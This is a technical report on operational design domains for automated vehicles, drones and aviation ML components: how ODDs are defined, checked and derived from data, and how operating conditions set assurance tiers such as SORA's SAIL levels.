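# Assurance tiers for AI systems based on their operational design domain

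## What an operational design domain is and what an assurance tier adds

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions for which engineers design a system. For an automated bus, these might be certain streets, a top speed and dry weather; for a drone, a height limit and open countryside. An assurance tier is a class that sets how much safety evidence a system's developer must supply and who must check it. The two are linked because a system's safety depends on its surroundings. A vehicle that is safe enough on a fenced test track may be dangerous outside a primary school, even with the same software. Regulators and standards bodies in several industries therefore consider operating conditions when deciding how much evidence to require or where a system may run, though in quite different ways.

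### The definition in SAE J3016

The term became established in work on road vehicles through SAE J3016, a standard best known for sorting driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, first issued the standard in 2014. That version used the phrase "driving modes", which SAE later dropped as imprecise because it left out many of the conditions that matter.

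SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines an ODD as the "operating conditions" under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and any traffic or roadway characteristics that must be present or absent. The list is open-ended, since the definition introduces it with "including, but not limited to".

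A feature is a single function, such as motorway driving or self-parking, and one car may have several. Each feature has exactly one ODD, which can include many variables, and the feature works as designed only when all of them are within their limits at the same time. One of the standard's examples is a driverless vehicle for use only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. That vehicle is outside its ODD if it drives on the base at 10 mph after dark, or on a public road at noon.

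Brief lapses are harder to judge, because the edge of an ODD can depend on how long a condition lasts as well as on the condition itself. SAE International describes a highway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature continues by following a digital map and the vehicle in front, but when they later fade for longer, it alerts the human to take over.

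*Setting AI in context* (Heyn et al., 2022) criticizes the definition for leaving much room for interpretation, including on how a developer could argue that an ODD is complete. The criticism is fair, and the problem is hard to avoid when the list of conditions is open-ended. Standard taxonomies of conditions reduce the ambiguity somewhat.

### A campus shuttle

Low-speed shuttles are a convenient example because they already have their own standard. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2021), or ISO 22737, specifies test procedures and requirements for the ODD, system and minimum performance of low-speed automated vehicles on predefined routes. ANSI (2021), the American standards institute, lists university campuses among the places where such vehicles could be useful. According to the US National Academies, typical shuttles carry six to 22 passengers. Some travel at 15 mph, and operators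 have put vehicles capable of 25 mph into mixed traffic. The National Academies also report that services circulating around a campus or neighbourhood usually run on closed loops of 3 miles or less.

An invented shuttle that fits those figures might have the following ODD.

| Condition | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Route | One mapped 2-mile loop on campus roads | Any other road, including a detour |
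| Speed | Up to 15 mph | Above 15 mph |
| Weather | Dry, or light rain | Heavy rain, fog, snow or ice |
| Light | Daylight | Dusk and night |
| Other road users | Pedestrians, cyclists, slow service vehicles | Through traffic from the city |

Some of these limits come from the sensors and some from the vehicle. Hawkins notes in *Defining the operating environment* that cameras may work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles, and that water or ice on the road lengthens stopping distances. SAE International adds in a footnote that a manufacturer may also set an ODD for reasons unrelated to technology, such as revenue or risk management. The university in the example might exclude the night because nobody rides the shuttle then.

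Different products have different ODDs, and one need not be larger than the other. *OpenODD Concept Paper 2*, from ASAM, a standards body for automotive testing and simulation, compares shuttles with a "motorway chauffeur" system, whose ODD may consist of a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions. The motorway system travels much faster, but the shuttle has to cope with students on bicycles.

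### Designed for, met, and handled well

People often use the same words for the conditions a developer designs a system for, the conditions it encounters, and the conditions in which it performs well.

The ODD covers only the conditions the developer designs for, and the developer can write it before the system has driven at all. The conditions the system then meets depend on where and when someone runs it. ISO 34503, the international standard for describing ODDs, calls the conditions in which an automated driving system is expected to operate the "target operational domain". Both FAME's *Target operational domain* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, and BSI (2023), the British standards body, point out that this may include conditions outside the ODD. For example, a campus in Minnesota will have snow in January even if its shuttle's ODD excludes snow. *Formalization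 of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines a narrower "current operational domain", meaning the value of each relevant condition at the vehicle's present place and time. A moving vehicle has to compare these values with its ODD.

A system can perform badly even within its ODD. This is most troublesome when it contains a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The component's effective domain is the set of conditions in which it actually performs acceptably. Suppose the shuttle's developers trained its camera software mostly on footage from summer middays. On a dry October afternoon, with the sun low over the road, the software misses a cyclist. The shuttle was on its route, in daylight and below 15 mph, all within its ODD, so a monitor that checked only the ODD's limits would not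 have stopped it. Snow is easier to handle because the vehicle can have a rule for it. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up*, argue that a domain described in human terms is fundamentally different from the one a learned component actually has, a problem that drafting the ODD more carefully does not remove.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. The shuttle might drive well at night, but if nobody has designed or tested it for night driving, the developer has no grounds for saying so.

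Published descriptions often blur these distinctions. ASAM describes an ODD as the environment in which a vehicle "can drive safely". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes it as the conditions in which a vehicle is "capable of operating". Even SAE J3016 connects the ODD with the limits of a feature's "functional capability" when discussing the term, although its formal definition refers only to design. The formal definition is better because, if an ODD were by definition the place where a system is safe, "this system is safe within its ODD" would be true of every system, and testing could not count for or against it.

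### Why the same software can need more evidence

Safety engineers use a few terms when working out what evidence a system's operating conditions require. A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as a shuttle failing to brake for somebody on a crossing. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Exposure is the share of operating time that a system spends in a given condition, such as with pedestrians close to its path.

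Operating conditions are part of the analysis from the start. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) describes a procedure by Stolte and colleagues in which experts use the ODD and a list of possible malfunctions to work out which hazardous scenarios could follow and what the consequences might be. In the case described, the experts' hazardous scenarios started from 14 distinct operational situations, which differed in factors such as the vehicle's position, its speed and the traffic around it. The procedure does not treat a malfunction alone as a hazard, since a failure to brake has different consequences on a loop full of pedestrians than on a track with walls.

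The more time a system spends exposed to a hazard, the stronger the evidence of its reliability must be. Suppose two campuses each run the same shuttle, with the same software, for 3,000 hours a year. Pedestrians are near its path for 2% of that time (60 hours) on the north campus, a business park, and for 60% (1,800 hours) on the south campus, among lecture halls. If both operators tolerate at most one failure to detect a pedestrian per year, a generous limit chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, the software may fail no more than once in 60 hours near pedestrians on the north campus and no more than once in 1,800 on the south.

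A tester needs about 3*N* hours without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that failures come less often than once in *N* hours. The north campus needs about 180 failure-free hours of testing near pedestrians, and the south campus needs about 5,400, thirty times as many for identical software. This rule assumes that failures arrive at a steady rate and that test conditions resemble real operation. The second assumption is often the weaker one.

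Higher speed also makes collisions more severe. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a shuttle at 25 mph has nearly three times the energy it has at 15 mph and, under the same braking, takes nearly three times the distance to stop. An operator who raised the speed limit ought to tolerate fewer failures to detect pedestrians, because each would be more likely to end in a death.

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements. Developers commonly set out that evidence in a safety case. Ryan and McDermid quote the usual definition of a safety case, "a structured argument, supported by evidence", intended to show that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. By that definition, a good safety case for the north campus does not by itself show that the vehicle is safe enough for the south campus, even if the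 vehicle is unchanged.

Hawkins sets out what such an argument must cover for an automated road vehicle. The developer must show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by returning control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimal risk. This last step is called the fallback. Evidence of good driving inside the ODD is therefore only part of the case. For example, the developer of a shuttle whose ODD excludes snow must also show that the shuttle can recognise snow.

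An assurance tier adds a decision about how strong the evidence must be. In a low tier, a regulator might accept the developer's own declaration and a modest set of tests, while in a high tier it might want far more data, examined by an independent body. Settling this beforehand helps both developers and the public, since otherwise each applicant would bargain over the standard of proof for its own product.

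### Three roles for an ODD

In such a scheme, an ODD can set the tier, limit the approval, or determine which evidence is relevant. This report organizes the schemes by these three roles, using its own division rather than one from a standard.

When the ODD determines the tier, an authority uses the operating conditions to decide how demanding the evidence must be. Drone rules come closest to this approach. A flight's specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI, depends partly on what lies beneath it and who shares the airspace. A similar scheme for shuttles would put the south campus in a higher tier than the north.

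An ODD that limits the approval sets the conditions under which the system may operate. The authority allows the shuttle to run only on its loop, by day, at 15 mph. How much evidence the developer had to produce may have depended on something else, such as the harm a brake failure could do.

Third, the ODD helps determine what evidence is needed. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a clear ODD narrows the range of scenarios a developer has to examine, and so can greatly reduce physical testing. Hawkins uses the ODD to define test environments and to judge coverage, the extent to which the training and validation data represent the stated conditions. Even a large set of motorway recordings would add little to the shuttle's case. Hawkins also warns that if the ODD omits a condition that matters, the assurance work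 may never consider it, and the hazard may first appear in service.

One ODD can have all of these roles at once, and they interact. If a developer cannot show that the system is safe enough within the defined conditions, Hawkins suggests that further restrictions may be necessary. The shuttle's developer could exclude rainy days from the ODD instead of collecting more data on wet roads. If the ODD also determines the tier, a narrower ODD may lower the burden of proof, which gives developers a reason to keep it narrow. That incentive seems healthy as long as the shuttle really doesn't operate in the rain.

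### Other grounds for a tier

Operating conditions are only one basis for a tier. Tiering by consequence of failure ranks a function by the harm its failure could cause, so an aircraft's flight controls need far stronger evidence than its reading lights. Tiering by capability ranks a system by what it can do, and suits general-purpose AI models whose developers cannot foresee every setting in which people will use them.

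Tiering by degree of autonomy sorts systems by how much they do without human help. The levels in SAE J3016 describe how human and machine share the driving. They look like tiers of this sort, but SAE International states that they impose no requirements and do not rank one system above another. Kim (2026) observes that the media and the wider public use the levels although SAE wrote them for experts. The latest edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy*, from September 2026, includes a note that it "is not a safety standard". A level is also a poor guide to how hard the driving is. Airport people movers have run at Level 4, with no human on standby, for decades, on fixed courses behind physical barriers. A Level 3 feature, which still relies on a human to take over, is technically much more demanding if it has to drive on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather.

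## How an operational design domain is defined

An ODD is precise enough when two people who see the same road and weather agree on whether the system may run there. Developers usually work towards this in four steps. They choose the attributes that matter, such as rainfall or speed, set a range for each, state which combinations of values they permit, and write the result in a form that a computer can check. For learned components, developers must also match the ODD to a body of data. One recent method derives the ODD from the data.

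### Choosing the attributes

Developers of road vehicles generally start from a taxonomy, a standard list of attributes arranged in a hierarchy. ISO 34503 sorts its attributes into three groups, which Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, borrow for aircraft. Scenery elements stay fixed in space, like roads and junctions. Environmental elements cover the weather and atmosphere, and also connectivity to outside infrastructure. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the system itself, including anything that might limit its performance. BSI's PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020, has the same three groups. The campus shuttle's loop is scenery, the light rain is environment, and the cyclists and the shuttle's own speed are dynamic elements. (A language model would need quite different attributes,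 such as the kind of user and the task.)

Each group divides further. In the version of the ISO taxonomy that Skoglund and colleagues encoded, scenery contains a drivable area, which contains a lane specification, which contains the lane's width, markings, type and direction of travel. The taxonomy is useful mostly as a checklist, because developers have to decide about details, such as lane markings, that they might not otherwise have considered.

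Omissions are still the main danger. According to Werner and colleagues, developers following ISO 34503 assume that any attribute missing from the ODD has no effect on the system, and they must then validate that assumption. A developer who leaves out the height of the sun is therefore in effect claiming, probably without realizing it, that the shuttle's cameras can cope with glare.

Skoglund and colleagues distinguish two ways of treating conditions that an ODD doesn't mention. A restrictive ODD allows only the conditions it lists, while a permissive one allows everything it doesn't exclude. If the shuttle's developer forgets about hail, the shuttle may operate in a hailstorm under a permissive ODD but not under a restrictive one. A restrictive ODD is the safer default, but it only limits attributes that somebody thought to list. If it covers precipitation but doesn't mention hail, hail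 is excluded, but if it doesn't cover the height of the sun, the shuttle may operate with the sun at any height.

China's national standard GB/T 45312-2025, issued in February 2025, widens the list and uses the term "operational design condition" instead of ODD. The Chinese motoring column 车圈寻访社 (2026), in *自动驾驶汽车的设计运行条件具体指什么？* ("What exactly are the operational design conditions of a self-driving car?"), explains that the new term covers the outside environment and also the states of the vehicle and the people on board. Where a human shares the driving, the system must monitor the driver's attention, posture and seat belt. It must also monitor the vehicle's speed and acceleration, and the health of subsystems such as sensors and high-definition maps. The column adds that the standard grades some weather conditions by number. Level 1 visibility, for example, means more than 200 metres and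 up to 500.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (2025), confirms the column's description of the basic rule. A manufacturer marks a condition as "allowed" or "not allowed". If a condition is allowed, the system must recognize it and keep driving. If not, the condition prevents the system from starting or causes it to exit.

The column makes the standard sound stricter than it is on two points. According to the column, manufacturers must make this declaration for every condition listed, but a note in the standard lets them select some of the basic elements and vary the level of detail. The column also describes the system as immediately blocking activation or exiting safely when it meets a forbidden condition, whereas the standard, in English translation, calls for "a reasonable control strategy", which gives manufacturers more latitude.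 For the occupant and vehicle states and the visibility grades, the column is a secondary source and should carry less weight than the standard's text. The column also treats the declaration as an acceptance of liability, though the declaration's legal force depends on the approval scheme it is part of.

Adding the vehicle's own state to the operational design domain seems right, because a shuttle with a dirty camera may be unfit to drive even when it is on its loop, in daylight, and below 15 mph.

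### Setting the ranges

Everyday words are too vague to make good limits. One engineer may take "light rain" to mean drizzle, and another may take it to mean a steady shower. A limit of "at most 2.5 mm per hour" removes this ambiguity, provided the shuttle can measure rain.

Under GB/T 45312-2025, conditions must be objective, clear and usable for building test scenarios, but some of the standard's own terms are loose. For example, manufacturers may describe road markings as clear or blurred, and the definition of a trunk road depends partly on the absence of entrances to buildings that attract "a large number" of vehicles and people. The State Administration for Market Regulation also asks manufacturers to state what severity of pothole they allow, "such as pothole size", but the clause sets no unit or limit, so two manufacturers could both allow potholes and mean quite different severities.

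The Chinese standard also requires the system to identify every condition in the definition continuously. This is useful because a vehicle can't stop at a limit it can't detect. But the requirement is hard to meet for machine-learning components. Werner and colleagues point out that some attributes have no sensor of their own and reach a model only indirectly, like the weather in a camera image. Developers still have to include those attributes in the ODD so that the training data covers them. They could keep two lists, one of limits for the vehicle to monitor and one of conditions for the data to cover.

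Another approach is to grade whole environments. *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, 2025) uses a scale from A, for ideal conditions, to E, for extremely challenging ones, based on criteria such as lighting, weather and geography. A single letter is easy to communicate, but it doesn't show which condition makes the environment difficult, even though a dark, dry road and a bright, snowy one may impair different sensors.

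### Permitting and excluding combinations

In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) divide an ODD into a taxonomy, meaning the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, meaning how the parameters depend on one another. Setting a range for every attribute therefore completes only the taxonomy. The ontology would include, for instance, how a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed, or how an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. The ranges are often fairly obvious, but Christensen, Köster and colleagues think the dependencies can be almost impossible to define beforehand.

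Two variables are enough to show the problem. Suppose the shuttle's operator has a year of driving logs, and the shuttle always slowed down in the wet. In dry weather it reached 15 mph. At 2.5 mm of rain per hour it never went above 8 mph. Its top speed fell steadily in between, so every minute in the log satisfies

speed ≤ 15 − 2.8 × rain

with speed in mph and rain in mm per hour. A developer who reads the lowest and highest values off the log will write "speed from 0 to 15, rain from 0 to 2.5". Both ranges are correct. Together they permit the shuttle to do 15 mph in the heaviest rain, which it has never done.

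On a graph, the two ranges form a rectangle with an area of 15 × 2.5 = 37.5. The area under the sloping line is 2.5 × (15 + 8) ÷ 2 = 28.75. The remaining 8.75, or 23% of the rectangle, has no data, and it includes the fastest driving on the wettest roads. The share without data grows with more variables. With three such pairs of variables, each pair independent of the others, data would cover only about 45% of the permitted space.

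Adding the sloping line to the ODD as a third condition would fix this, but not every format allows it. The Chinese standard lets manufacturers record associations between elements, but Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their tables, modelled on ISO 34503, can't express conditions that involve several parameters or change over time. In those tables, marking a value as "include" permits it with every combination of the other included values, so the empty corner is inside the ODD by default.

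### A specification a computer can check

Skoglund and colleagues wrote their ODD in Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files. Their templates follow ISO 34503, with separate modules for scenery, environment and dynamic elements. A template lists the attributes and gives each a type, a permitted range and sometimes a default value. The developer fills it in for a particular system, and the Pkl evaluator checks every value. If all are valid, the evaluator exports the result as JSON or another standard format that testing tools can read.

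In the paper's example, a road in Sweden, the template allows lane speed limits from 0 to 30. When the value 31 was entered, the evaluator produced no ODD and identified the rule that the value broke. The direction of travel has no default, so nobody can leave it out by accident. Lane width defaults to 2.7 metres, within an allowed range of 2.7 to 3.2. Defaults save work, but they also let values into the ODD that nobody has thought about, and the paper recommends setting safety-relevant values explicitly.

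In the same syntax, the campus shuttle's ODD might look like this:

```
class ShuttleCondition {
  route: "campus_loop"
  light: "daylight"
  rain: Float(isBetween(0.0, 2.5))                 // mm per hour
  speed: Float(isBetween(0.0, 15.0 - 2.8 * rain))  // mph
}

wetAndFast: ShuttleCondition = new {
  route = "campus_loop"
  light = "daylight"
  rain = 2.5
  speed = 15.0
}
```

The first block is the template, and the second describes one condition the shuttle might meet. The evaluator rejects `wetAndFast` because the highest valid speed depends on rain, and at 2.5 mm of rain it is 8 mph.

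The evaluator can't check whether the template is any good. The template doesn't define "daylight", so a file containing that word passes whatever the actual light. Skoglund's own template has true-or-false entries for clear and for blurred lane markings, which are machine-readable but still vague. It also gives a speed limit of 30 without a unit, so the reader has to know from elsewhere whether it means kilometres or miles per hour.

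Skoglund and colleagues judged their work against eight criteria of their own and found that it met five and partly met three: readability for human reviewers, management and tracing of safety requirements, and support for running tests. One reason for the partial results is that the Pkl code doesn't refer directly to the ISO taxonomy. Somebody has to translate the standard into code carefully by hand, and no later check will catch an error in that translation.

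### Sorting the data a component will meet

Aviation engineers have long specified operating conditions, usually as requirements for the whole aircraft. European guidance calls these conditions the operational domain and uses "ODD" only for the conditions of the part of the system that contains machine learning. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when engineers pass part of an operational domain down to such a component. It defines an ODD as a set of parameters, their admissible ranges and, where relevant, how often different values occur.

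They put the parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as air temperature, wind and dust. Operational parameters describe what the aircraft is doing, such as its altitude, speed and pitch. System health parameters define whether the component must work only when everything else works, or also with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. The last group resembles the vehicle states in the Chinese standard.

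One example is a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft may fly. A machine-learning component handles takeoff, and its ODD covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 (the Mach number is the aircraft's speed divided by the local speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too little data on takeoffs below sea level, so they restrict the learned model inside the component to altitudes of 0 feet and above. The component must handle takeoffs below sea level in some other way.

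The two ODDs are nested, and Kaakai and colleagues classify each data point by where it falls relative to them. The examples below are classified with respect to the learned model.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in intended use | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
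| Infeasible corner case | Limits that won't reasonably coincide | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 ft below sea level |
| Inlier | An outside point that a data error has moved inside | 20,000 ft wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft, at Mach 0.35 |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because a parameter is missing from it | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in warmer air than in training |

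A point's category depends on whose ODD it is. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model and ordinary data for the component around it. (The paper's formal definition of a corner case asks for "at least one" parameter at its limit, which would cover the edge cases too. Its examples make clear that two or more is the intended meaning.)

The categories are most useful for finding faults in the ODD itself. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. If records from service show takeoffs at Mach 0.5, either the component was never meant for cargo aircraft or someone forgot a requirement. If a requirement was forgotten, the developers should widen the ODD.

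Novelty data are harder to deal with. The takeoff ODD includes only altitude and speed, but warm air lowers the Mach number at a given airspeed. The model therefore receives an input that looks normal and responds as it would to a different situation. The size of the shift in the example, from Mach 0.3 to 0.225, is only illustrative, because at a constant airspeed it would require the absolute temperature of the air to rise by 78%.

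Kaakai and colleagues observe that a monitor may be unable to catch novelty data during operation. It can only detect differences in parameters the developers have already defined. Sometimes the model's output goes out of range and reveals the problem, but otherwise engineers have to find the missing parameter through testing, a review of the ODD or service records. In the case of the shuttle that failed to detect a cyclist against a low October sun, the missing parameter was the sun's height. Engineers can use the categories to name and classify such a failure, but not to determine which parameter to add.

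### From the aircraft to its learned component

Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) turned this step into a procedure to help developers meet the objectives of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA asks for both an operational domain and a component's ODD but prescribes no method for writing them.

Their test case is PYCASX, an experimental system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. Existing collision-avoidance systems look up their advice in very large tables, which PYCASX compresses using neural networks. One network, VCAS, advises pilots to climb or descend, and another, HCAS, advises them to turn.

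The procedure starts with a plain description of who will use the system and how, which the developers use to write the operational domain. PYCASX's operational domain covers class C airspace between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, anywhere on Earth, with aircraft flying at up to 600 knots and climbing or descending at up to 5,000 feet per minute. It excludes adverse weather. The developers then break the system down into functions and identify which ones use machine learning. For each of those, they determine whether each attribute of the operational domain matters to the function and in what form the component perceives it. The table shows the result for some attributes in the ODD for VCAS.

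| Operational domain of PYCASX | ODD of VCAS | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of each aircraft, 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Relative altitude, −10,000 to 10,000 ft | Only the difference affects the advice |
| Latitude and longitude | Left out | VCAS resolves conflicts in the same way everywhere |
| Vertical rate, up to 5,000 ft/min either way | Unchanged | VCAS uses it directly |
| Terrain and structures excluded | Left out | Another system warns of them |
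| Flight rules and route type | Unchanged | They affect how aircraft behave, and so what the data look like |
| Pilot or remote pilot | Pilot reaction time, 0 s | Assumption from earlier research |
| GPS positioning | GPS inaccuracy, none | Assumption |

The new limits follow from the old ones. VCAS covers up to 60 seconds ahead. Two aircraft moving apart vertically at 5,000 feet per minute each will be 10,000 feet apart after a minute, which is the limit on relative altitude. The HCAS maximum distance of 122,000 feet also fits, since two aircraft flying toward each other at 600 knots each cover 20 nautical miles in a minute, or about 121,500 feet. The main attraction of the method is that an auditor can trace each number back to the operational domain.

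Werner and colleagues note that a component's ODD can end up larger than the domain it came from, because training a model on a wider range of data may make it perform better and more stably.

They also add two columns that a road vehicle's ODD usually lacks, one for the source of each value and one for its statistical distribution. The distribution matters because any estimate of a model's performance on new data depends on the assumption that the new data resemble the old. In the worked example, the distribution column is blank except for constants because the developers have not yet collected the data needed to fill it.

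The last two rows of the table are the weakest. The ODD sets the pilot's reaction time to exactly 0 seconds, which excludes every human pilot. Pilots take time to react to a warning, so a system that allows for the delay has to warn them earlier. The table makes a similar assumption about GPS error, on the grounds that GPS is accurate and large errors at high altitude are rare. Both assumptions are acceptable in a demonstration, and a strength of the method is that it lists them in a table where a reviewer can object to them.

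A European consortium, MLEAP, had earlier published an ODD for a similar collision-avoidance system with six attributes, against 16 for HCAS by the DLR paper's count. The shorter list omits the type of aircraft, so helicopters could enter the training data unnoticed. It also omits how sharply an aircraft can turn, which affects the best advice. The DLR paper doesn't test whether a network built to the longer ODD gives better advice.

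### Deriving an ODD from data

Four of the same DLR researchers have also taken the opposite approach. In January 2026, Christensen and colleagues published a method, since revised, that starts from records of conditions known to belong to the ODD and draws a boundary around them. It treats each record as evidence that conditions close to it also belong.

A record *i* is a point with one coordinate for each attribute *k*, such as rain or speed, after the developers have scaled the attributes to comparable units. For any new condition *x*, the method calculates how strongly record *i* supports it:

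αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ · Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ²)

This "affinity" is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance, in the shape of a bell curve. The widths σᵢₖ determine how far the support reaches along each attribute. The method then combines the support from all *N* records:

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ [1 − αᵢ(x)]

If two records give a condition affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, its total affinity, α(x), is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the ODD when α(x) reaches a threshold, ζ.

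The widths come from the spacing of the data. Let *m* be the median distance from a record to its nearest neighbour, and *d*ᵢₖ the distance from record *i* to its nearest neighbour along attribute *k*. With the default settings,

σᵢₖ² = (s · m)² · exp(−dᵢₖ / m), where s = √(ln N)

apart from a tiny lower bound that keeps the widths above zero. With 1,000 records, s is 2.63. A record whose neighbour is one median gap away along an attribute gets a width of 1.59 gaps, and one whose neighbour is three gaps away gets 0.59. Isolated records therefore vouch for less, so the ODD stays tight where data are sparse.

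Developers may also have records of conditions they know are outside the domain. If one of these gets too high an affinity, the algorithm finds the record contributing most to that affinity, narrows that record's curve by a fixed factor and checks again. The paper proves that this ends after finitely many steps.

Support from many records adds up, so a condition can pass a high threshold even if it is not close to any one record. A condition two widths away from a single record gets an affinity of only 0.135. If it is two widths away from each of 20 records, the total is 1 − 0.865²⁰, or about 0.95, which would pass a threshold of 0.9. The method therefore sets the threshold from data too. The developers hold back some records and choose what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude wrongly. With 999 held-back records and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the 100th-lowest affinity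 among them. If future valid conditions resemble the held-back ones, at most 10% will fall outside the domain.

This guarantee covers only needless exclusion, which costs the operator money. It does not limit how often the ODD includes conditions that should be outside it, and those errors can hurt people. To reduce them, the method relies on narrow curves and on any records the developers have that are known to lie outside the ODD.

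Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on invented ODDs whose true shape they knew, using 1,000 records. They compared it with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data. They scored each method by the area its region shared with the true one, divided by the total area the two regions covered. When the true ODD was a pair of separate discs, the new method scored 0.855 and the hull 0.488, because the hull fills in the gap between the discs. For a banana shape, the scores were 0.775 and 0.338. Kernel density estimation, a standard and closely related statistical method, ranked conditions slightly better than the new method on all four two-dimensional shapes. The claimed advantage of the new method is that it always gives the same answer for the same data, regardless of order, which matters to a certifier.

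It did much worse with five attributes, wrongly admitting 86% of the conditions outside the true region at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Setting the threshold from held-out data largely fixed this, and in a separate set of trials that included the five-attribute case, it correctly excluded between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside conditions.

The researchers then applied the method to VCAS, using 622,110 records, and HCAS, using 385,925. At the thresholds for a 10% limit, more than 99% of the conditions the method admitted were inside the known ODD. It admitted 59% of the test conditions inside the known ODD for VCAS and 46% for HCAS. The researchers attribute the shortfall to parts of the known ODD that the recorded flights did not cover.

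The comparison can't show whether the method captures dependencies between attributes, because the "known" ODDs are plain sets of ranges without any. These ODDs also differ from the ones in the other DLR paper. Here VCAS has a relative altitude of up to 3,000 feet and a 40-second look-ahead, compared with 10,000 feet and 60 seconds in the other paper, because the researchers studied only a subset of VCAS's conditions.

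In a more telling experiment, the researchers cut a hole in the VCAS data by removing every record with the aircraft within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly admitted 54.7% of held-out points from the hole. The new method admitted 4.2%, and only 0.55% once it was given records from the hole marked as outside the domain. On the shuttle's log, the new method should likewise exclude most of the region that combines high speed with wet conditions.

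The hole also shows a problem with defining an ODD by past use. VCAS exists for moments when two aircraft are seconds from a collision. Logs of ordinary flights contain hardly any such moments, so an ODD derived from them would tend to exclude the situations the system was built for. It can also include unsafe conditions. If the shuttle has driven through many low-sun afternoons and occasionally missed a cyclist, those afternoons are densely recorded and fall well inside the ODD. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived ODD reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. They haven't tested what happens when conditions in service differ from those in development, or when records are mislabelled. Their proof that the derived boundary approaches the true one as data accumulate assumes that records are spread evenly over the true ODD, which is practically never the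 case for operating logs.

They present the method as a supplement to expert judgement, which seems the right use for it. A developer could write the shuttle's ODD by hand, derive another from the log, and investigate every difference between them. It is less certain that an ODD derived from the log would be enough on its own for European approval. Werner and colleagues found EASA's guidance unclear on whether developers may base a component's ODD on collected data or must work down from the requirements of the whole system. They chose to start from the system requirements.

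## How operating conditions set the assurance tier for drones

In European drone regulation, the amount of safety evidence an operator needs depends largely on where the drone flies. Operators determine this amount with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a ten-step method that assigns each operation a tier from I to VI, called its Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL).

The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), an international group of aviation regulators, wrote SORA for nearly all drones, including ones that a person steers by hand, rather than for AI in particular. A drone gets the same tier whether it runs on conventional code or a neural network. Contributors to JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) include officials from the US, China and Australia and staff of drone companies such as Wing, Zipline and DJI.

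EASA adopted version 2.5 in September 2025 as an "acceptable means of compliance", a recognised way of meeting the drone regulation. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) left version 2.0 in force, but national authorities can stop accepting applications based on the older version. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), requires new applications to use version 2.5 from 31 March 2026.

The method covers the "specific" category, the middle of three legal categories. The "open" category below it is for low-risk flights that need no authorisation, and the "certified" category above it includes drones that carry people.

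### From a safety target to a tier

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the adopted text. The target for people on the ground is fewer than one death per million flight hours. The target for collisions with crewed aircraft depends on the airspace. It is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly avoid each other by sight, and one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. The intention is for drones to pose no greater risk to uninvolved people than crewed aviation does. The method does not cover privacy, cybersecurity or damage to infrastructure.

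No operator could demonstrate one death per million hours by flying and counting. SORA in effect splits the rate into two factors:

deaths per flight hour = losses of control per flight hour × deaths per loss of control

Here, "loss of control" covers any situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence", in EASA's phrase, or that the planned contingency procedures cannot handle. This includes a crash inside the drone's permitted area.

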